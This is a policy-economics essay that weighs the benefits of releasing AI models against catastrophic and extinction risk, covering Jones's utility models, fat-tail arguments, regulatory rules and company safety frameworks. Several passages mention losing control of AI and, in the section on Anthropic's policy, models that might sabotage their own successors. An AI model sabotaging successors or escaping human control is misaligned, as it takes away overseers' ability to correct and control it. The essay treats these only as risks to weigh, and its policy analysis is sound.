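In the last column, utility can never exceed 7, so no amount of wealth would justify a risk above 14.3%. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so someone with it would accept almost any risk for enough wealth.

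The starting value of 6 means that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. People with a lower value would accept more risk. Jones later valued 40 remaining years of life at about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption per year of life. At 4.5 instead of 6, the acceptable risk for a doubling of consumption would be 13.3% with logarithmic utility.

Halving the benefit, from a doubling of consumption to a 50% rise, cuts the acceptable risk by less than half, because people value the first half of the extra consumption more than the second. The acceptable risk falls by 39% with the logarithm (from 10.4% to 6.3%) and by 32% with the other function (from 7.7% to 5.3%). In the break-even calculation, halving the benefit halves the result, so the 34% forecast discount has more effect there than it does here. The discount reduces a doubling to a 66% rise, which lowers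 the acceptable risk by about a quarter with the logarithm and about a fifth with the other function.

The table also assumes that consumption would stay constant without AI. If it would instead double without AI and quadruple with it, the acceptable risk barely changes with the logarithm, at 9.4%, but drops from 7.7% to 3.7% with *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. People who will already be comfortable gain little from another doubling and have more to lose. This partly explains why Jones's acceptable risk falls so steeply at higher values of γ.

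Jones has since described a slower path than 10% growth in a 2026 article, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation. He argues that tasks AI cannot yet do will limit growth, as the weakest link limits a chain. Growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of these tasks, but that may take decades. Based on consumption thirty years from now, and assuming 2% growth without AI, lowering growth with AI from 10% to 5% cuts the acceptable risk from 26% to 12% with logarithmic utility, but only from 7% to 5% with *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. A forecast of very fast growth is therefore most persuasive to people with low risk aversion.

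There is still dispute over which function describes people better. *the rising premium of life part 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that rich countries like the United States have increased health spending per person about 13.5 times since 1950, after inflation, while incomes have grown about fourfold. If income were the only cause, a fourfold rise to today's level should have multiplied the money value of a year of life by about 5 with the logarithm and 32 with *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. The increase in health spending lies between the two, but it is an imperfect measure of that value because more treatments are also available now than in 1950. Income may not explain everything, according to the post, since middle-income countries today seem to value life more than rich countries did when they had the same income.

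Many experts' estimates of the risk are close to these limits. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. At γ = 2, someone who believes that figure should reject a doubling of consumption, while someone who accepts the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% from the 2022 tournament should take it.

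However, these risks, including Jones's 33%, are what people might accept to have AI instead of never having it, so they can't be used to defend skipping a short test. The regulator in the invented case is choosing between release now and release in six months. Suppose that people have 40 years to live and AI would double their consumption as soon as it arrived. If they waited six months, they would lose half a year of extra consumption out of 40. To avoid that wait, they should accept an added risk of at most about 0.13% with the logarithm, or 0.1% with *u* = 7 − 1/*c*.

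### Longer lives and later generations

Jones's result changes if AI also keeps people alive. He finds that if AI halves the death rate, even people with a γ of 3 should accept a risk of about 25%. A person who cares only about surviving has no reason to fear death from AI more than death from cancer, so a large enough fall in the risk of dying from cancer can outweigh the added risk from AI.

In the simplified version, lifetime utility is annual utility multiplied by the years people have left. If AI leaves consumption unchanged but extends the remaining 40 years to 50, lifetime utility rises from 240 to 300, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 240 ÷ 300, or 20%. Extra years of life do not have the diminishing value that extra consumption does, so an exaggerated forecast matters more for life extension than for consumption. Cutting the ten extra years by 34% lowers the acceptable risk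 from 20% to 14%. A company that promises medical breakthroughs should therefore expect close questions about how many years of life its model will add, and when.

Delay also does more harm if AI would lengthen lives. If 1% of people die each year and AI would halve that number from the day of release, a six-month delay would lead to the deaths of 0.25% of people. If the regulator counted every death equally, it should not accept that loss to avoid an extinction risk smaller than 0.25%. But few models would halve the death rate on the day of release, because new treatments need trials, factories and doctors.

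Counting future generations does not always lower the acceptable risk. If people who refuse the gamble never get AI, their descendants go without its benefits too. Doubling consumption for every generation then justifies the same 10.4% risk as before, because the possible gain and the possible loss grow in the same proportion. Jones also finds that people should accept large risks in exchange for lower mortality, even when he weights the distant future as much as the present.

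The result is very different if later generations will get AI's benefits even after a delay. Suppose their welfare is worth ten times as much as that of people alive today, which adds 60 to both sides of the comparison. Extinction would destroy all of that welfare, but a delay would not reduce it. The acceptable risk for a doubling of today's consumption then falls from 10.4% to 1.0%, or from 7.7% to 0.75% with the other function. A regulator who cares about future people should therefore be especially unwilling to risk extinction to get those benefits a little earlier.

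### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of GDP to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans reduced economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The comparison mainly shows that societies sometimes pay heavily to avoid a risk of this size, and Jones doesn't argue that 4% was the right amount.

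His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and devoting a whole year's GDP to the task would remove half of what is removable. An approximate formula for the best share of GDP to spend each year is

share ≈ (removable part × risk × value of life) − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × years)

A 40-year-old American would have about 30 years left when the danger arrived. Jones values those years at $7.5 million, or about 120 years' consumption after discounting. The formula gives

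(0.5 × 0.01 × 120) − 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 40% of GDP

That is too large for the approximation to be accurate, because people would cut their consumption so far that each dollar became much more valuable to them. Solving the model exactly gives 15.8%. The table includes two further results from the paper, which Klement reports in *preventing the terminator scenario*.

| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
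|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Value of life of $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Precautions cut the risk by 20% instead of half | 5.9% |
| Future generations count | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model many times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged above 8% of GDP and was at least 1% in most runs. In some runs it was zero, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. According to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion. That is more than forty times the cost of the delay in the invented case.

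The least certain input is how much safety the money would buy. In a rougher calculation, Jones assumes that spending 1% more would lower the risk by 0.01% of its current level, and multiplies that responsiveness by the risk and the value of life:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP

If spending were a tenth as effective, the answer would be 0.18%. The economist Danial Lashkari, who discussed the paper at a conference, pointed to huge uncertainty about its inputs but praised Jones for tackling an important question without waiting for better data. A large safety budget does not make every precaution worthwhile, so the regulator still has to ask what its own six-month test would achieve.

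Jones has been on leave from Stanford since June 30, 2026, working as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic. The company approached him after he had written both papers, so the job cannot explain their conclusions. Readers can also check how each assumption in the papers affects the results, which they usually can't do with a company's private forecast.

Some researchers avoid putting a price on catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its models and safety research. In one scenario, using much more computing power for safety research lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 8% and reduces the value customers get from five years of AI services by 13%. Gan reports both numbers and leaves readers to weigh them.

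Break-even analysis can still give the smallest loss that would justify the sacrifice. Dividing 13% by the 67-point fall in risk gives 19%, so the policy is worthwhile if losing control of AI would be worse than losing about a fifth of five years' AI services. Most people would immediately agree that it would be worse. It is less clear whether the policy would work, because the 75% comes from one forecasting group's judgement and nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk.

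A smaller effort does not change the conclusion much. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the risk falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, the same sacrifice lowers it to 14%, and the break-even loss is slightly more than the whole period's services. That is still far less than most people would give up to keep control of AI.

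### Counting the zeros

In September 2026, the economist Justin Wolfers brought these ideas to a wider audience with his essay *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, which applied costs, benefits and utility functions to AI safety. A few days later, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026) answered the objection that so much of the American economy depends on AI that the country cannot afford to slow down.

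Wolfers replied that Americans should get "a little more comfortable with losing that bet". The money investors have put into AI amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth. If AI can improve itself and speed up the discovery of new ideas, the possible gains and the possible disasters are both vastly larger, perhaps quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. Wolfers argues that the trillions investors could lose are too small to matter by comparison.

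This is a good answer to people who treat the investment boom as a reason to hurry. Investors have already spent much of the money, and a regulator cannot recover it by approving an unsafe model. But the argument does not settle whether to slow down, since estimates of AI's benefits are also very large. In November, Wolfers and Vanek Smith (2026) supposed in *One Quadrillion Dollars* that AI would permanently raise American productivity by 50%, adding $15 trillion a year. Valued like a bond paying 5% interest, that income is worth $15 trillion ÷ 0.05, or $300 trillion. Scaling this up to the whole world gives roughly $1 quadrillion.

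Their $1 quadrillion figure is a potential value, because it counts the full gain from the start. It also covers AI as a whole. Delaying all of AI by six months would cost about 2.4% of that, or $24 trillion. If extinction is an $80 quadrillion loss, the delay breaks even when it reduces the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. Giving up AI forever would require a reduction of 1.25 percentage points. Both thresholds would be ten times as high if the analyst valued each life at $1 million, so even with a benefit this large, the analyst still has to choose a value for life and estimate a small probability.

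Wolfers also points out that market forces could leave most of the gains with a few owners of scarce resources, and that economists have no special authority on the ethical question of whether to accept this. The distribution affects the acceptable risk too. Suppose, in the simplified version of Jones's model, that average consumption doubles but a tenth of the population receives the whole increase, so their consumption rises elevenfold and everyone else's stays the same. If the regulator weights each person's utility equally, the acceptable risk falls from 10.4% to 3.8% with logarithmic utility and from 7.7% to 1.5% with *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. The other nine-tenths would bear the same risk of death and gain nothing, so none of them should accept any risk for their own sake.

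### Extreme tails

All of these calculations use a single size of disaster. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that in climate policy most of the expected harm may come from outcomes so extreme that nobody has data on them. If he was right, an analyst who studies only the likely outcomes can miss most of the expected harm.

How much the largest losses matter depends on how quickly their probabilities fall as the losses grow. In the invented case, reducing the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 1 percentage point is worth $10 billion. Suppose the test also reduces the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 0.01 percentage points and of a $100 trillion loss by 0.0001 percentage points, and that the reduction keeps shrinking a hundredfold each time the loss grows tenfold. These two larger losses add $1 billion and $0.1 billion, and the total never exceeds about $11.1 billion, however many larger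 losses the analyst includes. But if the reduction shrinks only tenfold each time, every larger loss adds another $10 billion, and the total grows without limit as the analyst includes more of them.

A distribution has *fat tails* when extreme outcomes are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Wolfers and Vanek Smith illustrate the danger with a turkey that has been fed every day and feels safest the day before Thanksgiving.

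Weitzman attributed fat tails to uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary. If an analyst knew the variation exactly, extreme outcomes might be negligibly rare. An analyst who has to estimate it from a few observations must allow for it being much wider than it looks, which makes extreme outcomes more likely in the forecast. Weitzman combined this with a standard utility function in which the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. The expected loss then becomes infinite, and society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk. He called this the "dismal theorem".

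Critics, including the climate economist William Nordhaus, replied that the infinity came from the utility function. People accept small risks of death every day to save time or money, so they do not treat death as infinitely bad. In the simplified version of Jones's model, death lowers utility from 6 to zero, so the expected loss for people alive today cannot exceed 6, however fat the tail is. Weitzman recognized that putting a finite value on survival would remove the infinity, but the answer would then depend heavily on the value chosen.

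The dismal theorem could also justify any precaution. Someone can imagine a tiny chance of catastrophe from an asteroid, a physics experiment or a new crop, and if each had an infinite expected loss, society would have no way to decide which to prevent first. An AI company could use the same argument by saying that its model has a small chance of stopping a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Delaying the model would then have an infinite expected loss too, and subtracting one infinity from the other gives no answer.

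These replies defeat the claim that society should accept any sacrifice, but analysts still have to decide how to treat the worst outcomes when nobody can estimate their probability. Leaving them out amounts to giving them a probability of zero, which is probably a bad estimate. The regulator can include them without letting them decide everything by asking for a mechanism. Someone who wants to add extinction to the case for a six-month test should explain which fault could lead to it, how the test would find that fault, and why the developer would otherwise miss it. The company should have to explain its pandemic claim in the same detail.

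## How current rules and company policies count benefits

In the hypothetical case, the $10 billion of avoided harm outweighs the $6.9 billion cost of the delay, but the law determines whether the regulator may act on that comparison. Some rules require officials to weigh gains against harm, some forbid risk above a certain level regardless of the gain, and some determine who loses when neither side can prove its case.

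### Balance, ceiling and burden of proof

Under a *balancing* rule, officials choose the option with the larger expected net benefit. The best argument for it, from Furman, is that people die from delay as well as from accidents, and balancing counts both. It also requires officials to state what they are giving up, so that others can object. But every error in the benefit forecast directly affects the comparison. In the invented case, any benefit above $10 billion leads to release, so a forecast 45% too high is enough to reverse the result.

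A *risk ceiling* is a maximum permitted risk that no amount of benefit can raise. Suppose the law forbids releasing a model with more than a 1% chance of a serious fault. The invented model has a 2% chance now and a 1% chance after the test, so the company must wait, whether the delay costs $6.9 billion or $50 billion. The moral argument for a ceiling is that the people exposed to the danger are often not the ones who gain, and they never agreed to the trade. The practical argument is that officials have to check only one uncertain number, the risk, instead of two. However, a company that can't get approval by exaggerating the benefit still has a reason to understate the risk, because lowering the estimate from 2% to 1% would let it release the model without waiting.

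Ceilings can also be too lax. With a limit of 3%, the company could release at once and skip a test that is worth $3.1 billion more than it costs. Britain's Health and Safety Executive avoids this by combining two rules. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. Below that limit, whoever creates the risk must still reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A limit on each model also doesn't limit the total risk. If ten models each have an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, the chance of at least one is 9.6%.

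The *burden of proof* decides which side loses when the evidence is weak. When nobody can estimate a harm well, an average may be little more than a guess, but the law can at least give the better-informed side a reason to produce evidence by placing the burden there. That favours putting it on the developer, as does Gibson and Tang's advice to err on the side of caution. The best argument for putting it on the government is Levine's point that regulators rarely learn of the inventions they prevent.

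The two groups of experts in the invented case put the avoided harm at $3.5 billion and $28 billion. Suppose that whoever has the burden must win on both estimates. The company then has to show a benefit above $28 billion, while the government has to show that the benefit is below $3.5 billion. The same model gets different treatment under each rule:

| Rule | Benefit of $50 billion | Benefit of $10.5 billion | Benefit of $6.9 billion |
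|---|---|---|---|
| Balance against $10 billion of harm | Release | Release | Test |
| Ceiling of 1% | Test | Test | Test |
| Company must prove its case | Release | Test | Test |
| Government must prove its case | Release | Release | Release |

If a rule weighs benefits against safety costs, a company can win by inflating its forecast of the benefits. It can also win this way when it has the burden of proof, but it has to inflate the forecast much more. When the government has the burden, the company doesn't need a forecast to win.

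### American federal rules

Federal agencies in the United States weigh benefits against costs under a 1993 executive order, which tells them to adopt a rule only if its benefits "justify its costs". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to do the analysis in Circular A-4, which it issued in 2003 and proposed revising 20 years later. Hay and Xie (2023) compare the proposed revision with the original in *Circular A-4*. The revision took effect in March 2024, but OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, which is still in force.

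The 2003 Circular calls for agencies to compare a rule with what would happen without it. An agency that followed this advice could not credit one policy with the whole gain expected from AI, as CCIA did. The Circular suggests the break-even calculation for effects that nobody can price. It also calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year. A rule requiring six months of testing for every powerful model would probably pass that threshold, so the agency would have to publish a range for the forgone gains.

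The Circular has no standard percentage for correcting an optimistic forecast. An agency could still apply a forecast discount like the 34% in the invented case, but it would have to explain the choice. Judges seldom redo an agency's calculations, but they can strike down a rule if the agency gave no reason for an important assumption.

Going back to the 2003 version also lowered the present value of distant harms. Under that version, agencies are to discount at both 3% and 7% a year, whereas the revised version's rate started at 2% and fell to 1.1% for effects more than a century away. A $1 trillion disaster in 30 years is worth about $552 billion today at 2%, $412 billion at 3% and $131 billion at 7%. The rate hardly matters for a six-month delay, but it could determine whether a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe in the 2050s passes a cost-benefit test.

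Federal agencies must do more than weigh a new rule's costs against its benefits. In January 2025, Executive Order 14192 required them to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one, and to keep the total cost of new rules within a fixed limit. That limit doesn't account for the accidents a rule prevents. If an agency counts forgone AI gains as a cost, an inflated forecast of those gains could block a safety rule whose benefits easily exceed its costs.

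### Acceptable risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act works more like a limit on risk. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the developer must reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to things like public health or security. Companies can sign a code of practice for these models to show that they comply. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

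None of these operative words mentions economic gains, so Google's forecast of €1.4 trillion a year for Europe's economy has no obvious place in a decision about one model. Such forecasts have more influence earlier, when politicians decide how strict the law should be or when it should take effect.

The developer also has the burden of proof, because it must document its reasoning for the European Commission. But the law sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable". Each company writes its own criteria and has to justify them. A company that expects enormous benefits from its model could set looser criteria without mentioning those benefits.

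### State laws leave the rule to the company

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and a risk qualifies under the law only if it is a "foreseeable and material risk". SB 53 doesn't set a maximum acceptable level for that risk or specify whether benefits can justify it. A company may weigh the risk against benefits or set a ceiling on it, and the state will enforce whichever approach the company chooses.

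The law largely made existing company practice mandatory. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

SB 53 forbids any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", which could include understating the chance of a disaster, but it has no matching ban on false statements about benefits. A company that overstates the economic gain would have to worry only about other laws, such as those protecting investors and consumers.

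The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often decide whether a risk was unreasonable by comparing it with the burden of avoiding it, so they could have weighed a model's benefits when applying the ban. Later amendments dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. From January 2027, large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

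Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can achieve more when a company's framework sets a maximum risk, because the auditor can check whether the company exceeded it. If the framework only promises to consider benefits, the auditor can confirm only that the company considered them.

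### Making the government prove the danger

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under this bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

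The word "imminent" would matter as much as the burden. In the invented case, there is a 2% chance of an undiscovered fault, and the regulator wants six months to look for it. The regulator would find it hard to present that to a judge as an imminent danger. A test is most useful before anyone knows what is wrong, when the government would have the least to show a court. The developer would hold most of the evidence and could win by not volunteering it.

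There is a reasonable case for such a rule as an emergency power, since governments commonly have to justify steps as drastic as a court order that stops a product immediately. The rule makes much less sense as the only way to delay a release. In its June legislative proposals, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, which requires a risk to be foreseeable and material, and a risk can be both without being imminent.

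American drug law counts a claimed benefit only after the manufacturer has demonstrated it. Before the FDA approves a medicine, the manufacturer must show that it is safe and provide "substantial evidence" from controlled studies that it works. The FDA then weighs the benefits against the side effects. Requiring evidence first leaves little room for inflated forecasts, but patients have to wait while the studies run. A company would also struggle to run trials of every use of a general-purpose AI model that contributes to a figure like $100 billion a year.

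### From a ceiling to a balance at Anthropic

State laws let developers set their own rules for releasing models, so most releases are governed by company policy. Anthropic's policy has moved from setting a limit on risk towards weighing risk against benefits. GovAI explains that the original policy required safeguards to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and committed the company to pause if it could not implement them in time. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still promised that, if the required safeguards were late, the company would act promptly to reduce interim risk "to acceptable levels".

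Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, says the company aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the risks it has identified "are justified by corresponding benefits". The earlier ceiling on risk is now a recommendation for the whole industry. For example, a developer whose models could sabotage their own successors should make a strong argument that the models will not do so in a way that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

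Its reason is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If the most careful company paused while others continued, it would lose its chance to do safety research, and the least careful developers would set the pace. The argument is serious, but it relies on a forecast of what the company will do with its position, and that forecast is even harder for an outsider to check than a sales forecast.

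The first Risk Report under the new policy found that Anthropic's work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Anthropic listed benefits without giving them a money value, including discounts of 70 to 75% for non-profits, tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, safety techniques that other developers could copy, and advice to policymakers. It tried to count only what it contributes beyond the rest of the industry, which is the right starting point for measuring incremental benefit. Anthropic also said the section was brief because the risks were low, and that the section might become more important as they rose. If so, the company would depend most on its estimate of benefits when a mistake would be most dangerous.

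Most of the listed benefits come from Anthropic being a leading AI company, not from any particular model. This argument can justify every release unless somebody asks how much one delay would weaken the company's position. Suppose, in the invented case, that society gains $100 billion from having this developer among the leaders, and that six months of testing would reduce its chance of staying there by 2 percentage points. The delay would then cost another $2 billion, for a total of $8.9 billion, which is still less than the $10 billion of avoided harm. At 5 percentage points, the total would be $11.9 billion, which is more than the avoided harm.

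In its August 2026 report, Anthropic again concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by Mowshowitz, quotes the company's estimate that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The commentary gives no similar figure for the benefits, which it describes as a list of good practices and policy positions. Anyone repeating the comparison would have to supply their own estimate of the benefits.

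### When a competitor has already released

Several company policies let a competitor's behaviour change a decision. Under its policy, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also match its competitors' precautions if all those at the same level can make strong safety arguments. If a rival is close behind and careless, neither promise applies, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

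OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. It requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment, but it sets no numerical limit on that risk. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the framework that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

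In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Finding out which rule governed a release therefore requires knowing which document OpenAI applied.

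Google DeepMind and Meta had similar provisions in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said the company's adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* reserved its most severe category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a competitor released an equivalent model, Meta's model would no longer be unique and could move into a less severe category without having changed.

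These clauses depend on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to the risk other models already pose. The same incremental reasoning reduced the company's $50 billion to $10.5 billion, and it is sound if the analyst applies it to both harms and benefits. In the invented case, if a rival's model would do 30% of the damage anyway, the avoided harm falls to $7 billion. But customers could probably get some of the benefit from the rival too. If that share is also 30%, the cost of delay falls from $6.9 billion to $4.8 billion. An analyst who adjusted only the harm would compare $7 billion with $6.9 billion, and the test would seem barely worth doing when the case for it is clear.

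Marginal reasoning can also fail when everyone uses it. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help a criminal plan the same attack, and any one of the models would be enough. Each company can truthfully say that withholding its model would prevent nothing if the other four release theirs, so all five release and the attack happens. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If the industry's total risk is high and the company relies on a marginal-risk argument to continue, it must explain the comparison with competitors, describe the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's financial interests, must both approve the report.

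### Judging one's own forecast

The usual worry about a company that assesses its own product is that somebody will lie, but honest staff have a conflict of interest as well. Part of it is that the company bears only some of the harm. Suppose that the developer in the invented case has $100 billion of assets, so that it could pay at most a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. The test is then worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company. If releasing six months earlier would bring in $3 billion of profit, the company comes out $2 billion ahead by skipping the test, while society loses $3.1 billion. (This leaves out the damage to the company's reputation.)

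The same interest affects both estimates at once. A team that hopes to launch may accept the uncorrected benefit of $10.5 billion and persuade itself to halve its estimate of the avoided harm, to $5 billion. Neither mistake is outrageous, but together they triple the ratio of benefit to harm, from 0.69 to 2.1.

Anthropic's assessment of itself was favourable, but Mowshowitz writes that "obviously they cannot be objective about this". He sees merit in several of the claimed benefits, and says much depends on how the company behaves in future. The evidence about risks can also be thin and internal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that in February Anthropic had judged whether its models could automate research mainly by surveying 16 of its own employees, because the models had become too capable for most of its tests.

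Anthropic's policy leaves the final judgement on risks and releases to its chief executive and a designated safety officer. It includes some useful checks: at least 200 employees must see the full Risk Report, staff can report violations anonymously, and external reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. But the policy guarantees a full external review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information an outside researcher would need. The topics it sets for reviewers are mostly about risk. Reviewers may dispute any key claim, including one about benefits, but they don't have to look for the forecast behind it. Adding that task would improve the policy and take little extra work, since the reviewers already have the document.

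### Proposed limits on capability

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a ceiling on what models can do, rather than on the chance that they cause harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI developers to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

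They also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this means no benefit could justify crossing that line, however large the forecast. In a separate policy document, OpenAI says it should meet certain safety bars even if doing so slows the growth of capabilities. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards work before moving up.

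A limit needs a yardstick. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity*, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains that it measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and that the limits would be based only partly on it. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*_*N* to the *N* pieces of text that actually come next, then

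perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*N*)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives the right words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity. Such a limit is attractive because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate its perplexity without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

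Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, can make it much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could also raise a model's perplexity by adjusting it to spread its probabilities more evenly, while its first choice of word, and so most of its behaviour, could stay the same.

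Kaplan's criticisms concern the measure used to set the limit and don't undermine the case for having one. Each company would also gain commercially from a measure that restrained its rival first. A combination of measures would be harder to game, and could include direct tests of the dangerous abilities.

### Does every ceiling hide a judgement about benefits?

Economists often object that a ceiling on risk only hides the weighing of benefits against risks. A limit of zero would forbid almost everything, so anyone who chooses 1% has accepted some risk in return for some benefit. In the invented case, refusing to let the risk of a $1 trillion loss rise from 1% to 2% implies that releasing now is worth less than $10 billion. Applying the same ceiling to a model that finds cures and one that writes advertisements implies the same $10 billion threshold for both, which few people would defend.

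Mathematical methods of risk control still require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that continually estimates an AI system's risk and adjusts the system to keep the total within a budget that someone else must set. The budget is divided among the AI system's data, hardware and model. They prove that the risk stays within the budget under stated assumptions.

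The objection is right that benefits have to be counted at some point, but it matters when they are counted and who forecasts them. A town considers how much people value getting home sooner when it sets a speed limit, but it does not reconsider the limit for each driver who claims to be in a hurry. Similarly, a legislature can use forecasts from several sources to set a ceiling before any company has a product waiting, and an inflated claim about one model will not change that ceiling.

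An error in setting the ceiling, however, affects every later decision. Suppose a regulator sets the ceiling on the probability of a $1 trillion loss so that the expected loss equals the average benefit of a release. If the true average is $5 billion, the ceiling should be 0.5%. If the regulator relies on forecasts with the same bias as rail forecasts, it will think the average is $7.6 billion, set the ceiling at 0.76%, and allow every model about 50% more risk than it should. The regulator should therefore apply the forecast discount when it calculates the ceiling, but not when it makes decisions under it.

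Some ceilings do not come from such a calculation. Many people think it wrong to expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent, however much everyone else gains, just as they would not let a hospital kill one patient to save five. A ceiling based on this view contains no hidden estimate of the benefits, because no estimate would change it. People who hold this view still have to say how small a risk must be before it no longer requires consent, since every car journey puts strangers in some danger.

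## Delay, staged release and checking the claim afterwards

Besides allowing the model's release now or delaying it for six months, the regulator in the invented case could admit a few users first or grant an approval that expires. It can also hold the company accountable later for the benefits it promised. How well these options work depends on what people learn in the meantime and whether they can still act on it.

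### What waiting buys

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. A regulator that holds a model back can still release it later, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a model it released too soon. In the invented case, the six-month test costs $6.9 billion in benefits and avoids $10 billion of expected harm, for a net gain of $3.1 billion. The whole $10 billion is option value, because the test prevents harm only when it finds a fault and the company then fixes it. An analyst who added another sum for "option value" would be counting it twice. If the regulator would approve the model whatever the test found, the delay would still cost $6.9 billion but would prevent no harm.

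Waiting is worth much less when people can stop the harm after it starts. The $10 billion figure is based on a $1 trillion loss from a fault that gets through. Suppose instead that the company could switch the model off at the first sign of trouble and limit the loss to $100 billion. The test would then avoid an expected loss of 2% × 50% × $100 billion, or $1 billion, and immediate release would be better. With these numbers, the delay is worthwhile only if a fault would do at least $690 billion of damage before anyone stopped it.

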